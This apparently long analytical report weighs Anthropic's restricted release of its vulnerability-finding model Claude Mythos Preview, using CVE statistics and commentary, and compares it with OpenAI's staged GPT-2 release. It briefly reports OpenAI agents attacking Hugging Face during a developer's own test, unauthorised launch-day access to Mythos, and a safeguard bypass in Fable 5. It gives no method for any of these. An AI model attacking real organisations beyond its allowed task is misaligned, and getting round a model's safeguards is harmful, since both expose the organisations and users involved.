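According to the paper's abstract, AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". The evidence supports a weaker claim, which Mosk makes in the body of the paper, that attackers were not using the additional flaws. They might have used some of them later, and fixing those would be a real gain, but it would not appear in six months of data. Many of the attacks recorded after April probably relied on flaws that attackers had found before the launch.

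The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Relative to large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by an estimated 34%, but the 95% interval runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk describes even the decline in the share as suggestive, not established.

### How far to trust the 120%

Anthropic chose large American technology firms, which had the money and staff to search their code harder with or without Mythos. They also had other tools. *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, notes that Palo Alto Networks was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 alongside Mythos. Comparing such firms with each other would separate the effect of Mythos from those of resources and other tools better than comparing them with Chinese router makers. The table lists several versions of Mosk's estimate, with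 percentages calculated from the coefficients.

| Version of the comparison | Coefficient | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main result) | 0.784 | +119% |
| Same, by a method designed for counts | 1.136 | +211% |
| Same, allowing Glasswing firms their own earlier trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Same, allowing for the release of Opus 4.6 in February | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | 0.339 | +40% |
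| Imaginary launch a year earlier | −0.034 | −3% |

The equation can exaggerate the effect. Suppose disclosures grow by 50% everywhere and the model has no effect. A firm that goes from 30 to 45 a month gains 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, while a small firm that goes from publishing one flaw every second month to one in three months out of four gains only 0.17. The comparison would then show an effect of about 25% that does not exist, and most of the Chinese firms are that small. Mosk's count method avoids the problem and gives a larger effect, while using only the 27 best-known Chinese firms gives about 90%. The problem therefore does not account for the result, but it is a reason to distrust the exact figure.

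The gap would also have widened for reasons unrelated to Mythos if Chinese officials had started holding back more flaws after April. Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the law restricts what anyone may tell organisations abroad. Mosk found, however, that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch. One database that assigns many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products issued unusually few in June and July, which would widen the gap a little.

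The Opus 4.6 check matters more for judging the restriction, because anyone outside the barred countries could buy that model, so its contribution is not evidence for limiting access to Mythos. Accounting for Opus cuts the estimate for Mythos almost by half. This correction is probably too large, because it also attributes the March rise to Opus, although the partners already had Mythos by then.

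Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, the estimated increase is smaller, at 40%. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 5% to a rise of 107%, although a separate test designed for few treated firms gives stronger evidence of an effect. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 might have joined the programme in June. It therefore covers only two months after the launch, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. The estimate may be lower partly because the effect was still growing.

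Some of the comparison group may have had the model even before June, because Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. In May, Anthropic cited results with Mythos Preview from Cloudflare, which is one of the 26 in the group. Cloudflare publishes too few CVEs to affect the estimate much, but Oracle could affect it a great deal. Oracle is not a named partner, and its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September. If Oracle had Mythos from the start, the estimate of 40% is too low, but if it did not, other tools and more effort produced a larger rise than Microsoft's or Google's.

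No single firm drives the result, since leaving out each of the 13 treated firms in turn gives coefficients between 0.69 and 0.87. But the rise in disclosures was uneven across firms. Microsoft went from about 100 a month to 592 after June, while the Linux Foundation ended almost where it began.

### Ten thousand findings and a few hundred repairs

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The 13 firms would need almost two years to publish 10,000 flaws at the pace Mosk estimates, roughly 470 extra disclosures a month.

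Several differences explain the gap even if both figures are accurate. Anthropic's total covers more organisations, and it counts flaws when they are found, whereas a CVE usually appears only once there is a fix. Finders conventionally give vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw, and some flaws never receive a CVE. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare disclosures for April or May. A company that fixes a service running on its own servers has no patch to send to customers and little need to disclose the flaw.

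Outsiders could not check the total. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that confidentiality agreements had limited what partners could share until Anthropic relaxed them in May. The partners had asked for the agreements. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details.

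Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, which shows where findings stall. The figures below are from May and concern high- or critical-severity flaws, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had assessed it | 1,752 |
| The assessors confirmed a real flaw of any severity | 1,587 |
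| They also confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed findings were real, but only six in ten were as serious as the model had claimed. If the partners' 10,000 findings had not been checked more strictly, the number of serious flaws among them could be nearer 6,000. Of the 530 reports, 175 went to maintainers who had agreed to receive them unchecked, so some of those might also be false or less serious than claimed.

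Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day period still lay ahead and that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on volunteers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. In June it said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and repairing them.

The queue was still long about three months after the May figures. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger covered 2,736 of 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated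 only 51.3% that way.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed ones. That comparison is too harsh, because the 247 withdrawn and duplicate reports make up 9% of the ledger, close to the share Anthropic's rate implies, and withdrawing a report takes less time than writing a patch. The rate will be easier to judge when maintainers have dealt with the 2,096 reports still awaiting a confirmed fix.

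Customers of Claude Security repaired flaws much faster. According to Anthropic's May update, they patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with the public model Opus 4.7. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to persuade a volunteer first. Many defenders therefore lacked people to do repairs, a problem that access to a stronger model would not solve.

### The rise in disclosures across the industry

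Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, counts serious CVEs from 21 large vendors and open-source projects. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the monthly record was about 490. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The 21 include Glasswing partners such as Apple and Cisco, and others not named as partners, such as Adobe and Samsung.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly figures for everyone who issues CVE numbers. The last column adds its two highest severity classes.

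| Month (2026) | All CVEs | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April | 5,650 | 2,561 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| October | 17,004 | 8,491 |

The total fell slightly in the month of the announcement, then rose by a third between March and June. It more than doubled between June and October, when many more defenders had strong models through general sale, trusted access or open weights. This timing is consistent with the view that wide access leads to the discovery of more flaws than narrow access does, but it does not prove that view, because a flaw that a partner found in May might not become public until August.

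Spending is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argued that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same scale. It judged Mythos Preview a clear advance at writing exploits for flaws, but found the evidence that it was better at finding them less certain. The model's practical advantage in finding flaws may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

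There is also a dispute over whether the numbers show an AI effect at all. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* tested the 100 most prolific issuers of CVE numbers individually and found a recent acceleration at only 24. It criticised others for selecting a group of issuers, adding up their counts and declaring a spike. That criticism was fair when the company published it, during the June suspension of the Mythos models, but the overall total has since jumped, and that increase does not depend on which issuers are selected. The count can also lag far behind discovery, because people must decide whether each report deserves a number and have time to process it. At a July conference on AI and CVEs, speakers from the same company warned that a higher count does not automatically mean greater risk, which remains true (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026).

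### Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel

Mozilla reported one of the largest gains, finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite human researchers but said it had not revealed any new kinds of flaw. The security company Intel 471 notes that Opus 4.6 had already identified 112 problems in Firefox over two weeks in February, 22 of which received CVEs. OpenAI later found 81 more Firefox flaws with GPT-6 Cyber.

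The results for curl, a widely used data transfer program, were very different. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, which is among the world's most closely examined. Mythos Preview reported five flaws. By Garrity's account, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

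The two results are compatible because Firefox and curl differ in size and in how thoroughly they had already been searched for flaws. A defender who had never used AI tools could gain a great deal from Mythos, but might have gained much of that from a cheaper public model. A defender who had already used public models thoroughly may have lost little by being excluded from Glasswing.

CVE counts are a poor measure of the Linux kernel's security. Epoch AI points out that the kernel's maintainers began issuing their own CVE numbers in 2024 and assign them to thousands of routine bug fixes. Mosk's study counts about nine CVEs a month for the Linux Foundation before the launch, a total too small to include those numbers. OpenAI forwarded 304 critical kernel findings in November, but that count doesn't measure how many were fixed.

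OpenAI's wider programme is hard to evaluate with Mosk's method. The company has named few of the users it admitted, so researchers cannot tell which public records belong to users with access. Several Glasswing partners may also have used OpenAI's restricted models in the same months. If so, Mosk's estimate would include part of the benefit of both programmes.

### Unauthorised users

A restriction can keep a model from attackers only if outsiders cannot get around it. Quartz reported that Mythos Preview was breached on launch day. The breach was probably carried out by a private online group of AI researchers and enthusiasts, which *The Day After Mythos* describes using the model in early April, apparently out of curiosity.

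A few enthusiasts would not noticeably change the number of attacks, and neither report indicates serious harm. The episode still weakens the safety case for the restriction, because people without the resources of a state intelligence agency gained access almost immediately. Spies would have had more reason to hide their access. Mosk's analysis assumes that attackers did not have the model, which is probably true of most criminals but cannot be certain for every government.

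### Whether excluding others helped

Mosk's main comparison measures how access affected the firms that had it, but it cannot measure the effect of withholding the model from everyone else, because Anthropic would not have sold it to Chinese firms even if it had been generally available. The security gap that Mosk finds between firms in different countries therefore comes from Anthropic's earlier ban on Chinese customers at least as much as from Glasswing.

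The comparison with Western firms is more relevant to the question, but it can support either side. If the model raises disclosures by 40%, the excluded firms missed the gain that the partners made. The 26 comparison firms had been disclosing almost 200 flaws a month between them, so on that estimate they would have disclosed nearly 80 more a month with access. Whether that loss was justified depends on how many attacks general availability would have caused, which cannot be estimated from the records because they cover no period in which anyone could buy Mythos Preview.

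The number of exploited flaws may have held steady because attackers lacked the model, in which case the restriction worked. Or attackers may already have had more flaws than they had time to use, so that a better tool would have changed little at first. Epoch AI notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and caused no catastrophe when it went on general sale in April. But OpenAI's filters blocked exploit writing in the public version, so its release did not test the effects of unrestricted access.

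A natural experiment may come when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If attacks on unpatched software then rise sharply, but products the partners had already searched for flaws are less affected, the head start will have helped protect those products. That result would not show why Anthropic restricted the release, since the same firms would have found the same flaws if Anthropic had chosen them purely as sales prospects.

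## How observers judged the releases, and the GPT-2 comparison

Most of the best-known verdicts on the Mythos Preview restriction date from its first weeks, before anyone could measure its effect on software security. These observers relied heavily on Anthropic's own documents, so their agreement may add little evidence. A verdict is better evidence if the observer checked something independently or had nothing to gain from the conclusion.

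### Commentators who accepted the danger

The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted this time. He also checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in OpenBSD. OpenBSD's list of corrections included a repair from 25 March that matched Anthropic's description, and the surrounding code was 27 years old. This confirmed that the flaw was real and old, but not that finding it required an unreleased model. Willison was not a Glasswing partner and had no access to the model, which he said he could live with.

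He quoted Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with an older model, Opus 4.6. The older model had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These are Anthropic's own figures, but Mythos Preview later scored far ahead of most other models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for the same kind of task.

Willison also cited people who receive bug reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl was spending hours a day on them. Few people had Mythos Preview at that point, so most of these reports presumably came from models already on sale. They justify worrying about AI and hacking in general, but give little reason to single out Mythos Preview. Stenberg was unimpressed when he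 later saw what Mythos Preview had found in curl.

Bruce Schneier was suspicious of Anthropic but alarmed by the technology. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. But he wrote that the new models produced effective exploits without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. He cited AISLE's work with small models as a sign that the danger was not confined to Mythos Preview. He thought defenders had an advantage for the moment, because an AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find one and build an attack, but he expected stronger public models to erode that advantage. By May he had become more sceptical of Anthropic's reported results, which is a separate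 question from whether the model was dangerous.

Schneier's charge concerns the announcement more than the restriction. A company can restrict a model quietly, as OpenAI did in June with an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described that model as a rival to Mythos that arrived with far less fanfare or political resistance. Anthropic could therefore choose how much to publicise Mythos. Publicity had a defensive purpose, since software owners who expect a wave of patches can prepare for it, but it also promoted Anthropic's product.

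Some people in the security industry were less suspicious. One AI security worker quoted in Tsai's *Mythos and Glasswing* called the model and the programme "very big deals" and said that colleagues in the field had seen them as inevitable. Policy researchers who favour giving defenders early access supported the releases in principle but criticised both companies for lacking a plan to help the weakest defenders.

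Alex Stamos made the broadest claim about professional opinion. According to O'Brien, he told reporters in June that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. This was one person's impression, and it concerned the ban on Fable 5, not Anthropic's decision in April. A security professional could consistently support withholding a model that writes exploits and oppose banning a version that refuses to write them.

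In June, after using Fable 5, Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that it made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". He said he could therefore believe that the underlying model was better at exploiting software and that the cautious release was justified. He based this on his impression of the model's general quality and did not claim to have tested its hacking skills.

Thompson also sympathized with the cynics, who asked why Anthropic would sell a version of such a dangerous model two months later. But Fable 5's safeguards withheld most of the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous, so the sale is poor evidence of hype. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found suggests that Anthropic had overestimated those safeguards, but the danger could still have been real.

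The essayist Alberto Romero argued in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026) that a company leaving "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason. He admitted to knowing little about software security, so his verdict relied mostly on this inference. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company with no spare chips may give up very little revenue by withholding a model.

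### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's restricted models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. He compared the company to someone who says a bomb is about to fall on you and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (22 April 2026). He suggested that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

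The sum in the joke happens to match the value of the free usage that Anthropic had promised its partners, so at that stage Anthropic was giving them access rather than selling it, as the joke implied.

Altman had an obvious interest in the matter. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives had called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and redirected the company towards business customers. A reputation for having the strongest security model matters more to those customers than to any others.

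OpenAI had limited its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users on 14 April, before Altman's remark became public. That day its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported. On 7 May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to an approved group responsible for critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that its abilities were roughly on a par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

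OpenAI said its approach differed from a closed programme because it kept its general models on sale with safeguards and wanted to verify defenders instead of choosing them centrally. It did keep those models on sale, so Altman's objection to keeping a powerful model from the public is consistent with what OpenAI was doing at the time.

The second difference is much smaller for the most permissive models. OpenAI wrote in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber would let the company learn from "a smaller set of partners" under closer monitoring, and that it expected to widen access as its verification methods improved. Anthropic had made a similar promise in April. The two groups of partners also overlapped. Cisco, a launch partner in Glasswing, praised OpenAI's models in OpenAI's May announcement.

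The joke about the bomb shelter applies to both companies. OpenAI's announcement quoted an executive at the security firm Snyk, who warned that attackers were "already weaponizing frontier models" and called the partnership with OpenAI "a strategic necessity". Such a warning can be true and still help sell the product. Despite Altman's preference for broad release, OpenAI tightened its restrictions in September, when it judged GPT-6 Astra to be more dangerous.

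### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. He repeated the charge in August on the *All In* podcast, which he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Another investor, Gavin Baker, claimed on the podcast that Anthropic wanted only itself and the US government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Baker was relying on unnamed people's accounts of what Dario Amodei had said.

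Sacks accepted part of the safety case. In June he said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", which frightened everyone. He added that there was "some truth to it", since the model did have advanced cyber capabilities. This concession is more informative than his criticism because he had long opposed Anthropic and gained nothing by agreeing with it.

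He had interests on the other side. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, and says he made the same charge while he was still the administration's AI "czar". The charge reflects a general view of Anthropic's politics, so it adds little evidence about this release.

Regulatory capture also explains Anthropic's warnings to officials better than its decision to withhold the model, since restricting its own product placed no burden on competitors. The alarm contributed to government vetting, but Anthropic was the first company the vetting hurt, when Fable 5 went off sale for 19 days. That outcome is not evidence for the charge of regulatory capture, though it does not rule it out, since a strategy can fail.

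### How OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3

Critics soon cited GPT-2 as a precedent. Within a day of the Mythos announcement, surprisetalk (2026) shared a 2019 Slate article on the forum Hacker News, in a post titled *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter replied with a list of past OpenAI claims that now seemed overblown.

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and released a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other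 researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, wrote the GPT-2 announcement with five others. Sceptics can take this as a sign that the same people raise the same alarm whenever they build something new. It is also a reason to think the alarm in 2026 was sincere, since Amodei had taken a similar position before he had Anthropic customers to impress.

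OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model about nine months after the announcement. Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners and tried to measure the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small increase between the last two as a reason for publishing the full model.

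Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text generated by the full model, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far". When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for such misuse and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Until then it had mainly monitored the smaller versions, so its findings could not show that releasing the full model earlier would have been harmless.

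Observers at the time disagreed about whether the delay had achieved anything. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they publish. MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, who called the staged release "a useful experiment", while other researchers thought successful copies had made it pointless. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, some of which also chose to release theirs in stages.

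Willison (2024) writes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anybody could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Willison quotes Clark's retrospective, which compares forecasting AI risks to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when.

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently in 2020. It kept the much larger model, which Shevlane used as his main example of structured access, on its own servers and sold approved users access through a programming interface. At the launch, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model: sales would help pay for its research, such large models were expensive to run, and it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control.

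### Where the comparison with GPT-2 fails

In both cases, the developer warned about its model, restricted access to it and said society needed time. But the cases differ in most of the ways that matter for judging danger or commercial motive.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Convincing sample texts | Working exploits, and real flaws that vendors had repaired |
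| Users of the withheld model | Research and security partners | About 50 organisations |
| Payment | No paid tier | $25 and $125 per million input and output tokens, after free credits |
| Public access at first | A smaller version, free to download | None |
| Public access later | The full model, free to download, after nine months | Fable 5, on sale after nine weeks with most security work blocked |

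In 2019, OpenAI had to guess how people would use fluent generated text, and whether a cheap supply of it would make possible anything that paid human writers could not already do. Romero attributed that caution to ignorance, whereas Anthropic claimed to know exactly what its model could do. Anthropic's claim was also easier to check, because testers can establish whether a reported flaw in OpenBSD exists. Independent testers later confirmed that Mythos Preview could write exploits that earlier models could not. In 2026, outsiders still had to guess how many criminals would use such a tool and how much damage they would do.

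GPT-2 fits poorly with the view that restricted releases are mainly about revenue, because OpenAI never sold the withheld model and later gave it away. The delay may have brought publicity for the company, though not for a paid version of the model. Publicity helps a laboratory to find staff and money, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

Anthropic's partners, by contrast, were customers from the start. Anthropic published the price of Mythos Preview in the same announcement that explained the danger. GPT-3 is therefore a better precedent than GPT-2 for the commercial question, because OpenAI restricted it for both commercial and safety reasons and acknowledged both. Anthropic was less forthcoming in its April system card, which cited only the model's cyber abilities.

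GPT-3 also resembles the 2026 releases because its developer kept control of the model. OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights after publishing them. Keeping control makes early release less risky, which weakens the argument for withholding a model completely. Anthropic could answer that users would keep any exploits already written even after the company closed their accounts.

### Harms that did not occur

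As far as OpenAI could see, the harm predicted from GPT-2 largely did not appear in 2019. Critics conclude that the danger was never real, but that does not follow, because the precaution may have worked or the harm may have needed more time to appear.

The absence of visible misuse is evidence that a model was not dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence when the release was restricted to prevent misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and that a harmless model never leads to misuse. If a dangerous model on open release had a 10% chance of passing a year without visible misuse, a quiet year would lower the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to 9%. If a restriction raised the chance of a quiet year to 60%, a quiet year would lower the probability only to 38%.

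Developers can abuse this reasoning by treating harm as proof that they were right to warn and the absence of harm as proof that the restriction worked. The argument is credible only if they can say which attacks the restriction stopped and why attackers could not obtain the same ability elsewhere. That is difficult for GPT-2, because five groups had copied the model by August 2019 and the restriction could not have prevented anything after it ended a few months later.

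The claim that a delay bought time is more modest and easier to test, because one can check how people used the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's hope that the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did use the nine months for tests, partnerships and a detector, but it is unclear whether society adapted.

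Time is more useful in software security because a patch continues to protect users who install it, even after attackers obtain a better model. In June, Anthropic could cite 10,000 serious findings by its partners, a more concrete result of a delay than anything OpenAI could show in 2019. However, many of Anthropic's own findings in open-source software had not yet been patched.

A delay also gains time only if the restriction holds. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and lost control of the weights 12 days later. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview on its first day was a smaller failure, since the intruders apparently did not obtain the model itself. The same paper notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so even OpenAI's nine-month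 delay was not obviously too long.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents confirmed that such models can harm real organisations, which makes the fears of 2026 less hypothetical than those of 2019. But because the attack arose from a developer's own test, it does not show that restricting which customers can use the models prevents such harm.

False alarms also do harm. Defenders outside the programme go without a useful tool, and people who remember GPT-2 give less attention to the next warning. Clark drew a cautious lesson from the GPT-2 episode, in an excerpt that *GPT2 five years on* reproduces. He prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to acting confidently on one forecast, and warns that governments seldom give back powers they have acquired. Repairing old software is useful whether or not the worst predictions about AI come true. Keeping a model from most defenders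 is closer to acting on one forecast, because it helps only if attackers would otherwise have gained more from the model than those defenders would have.
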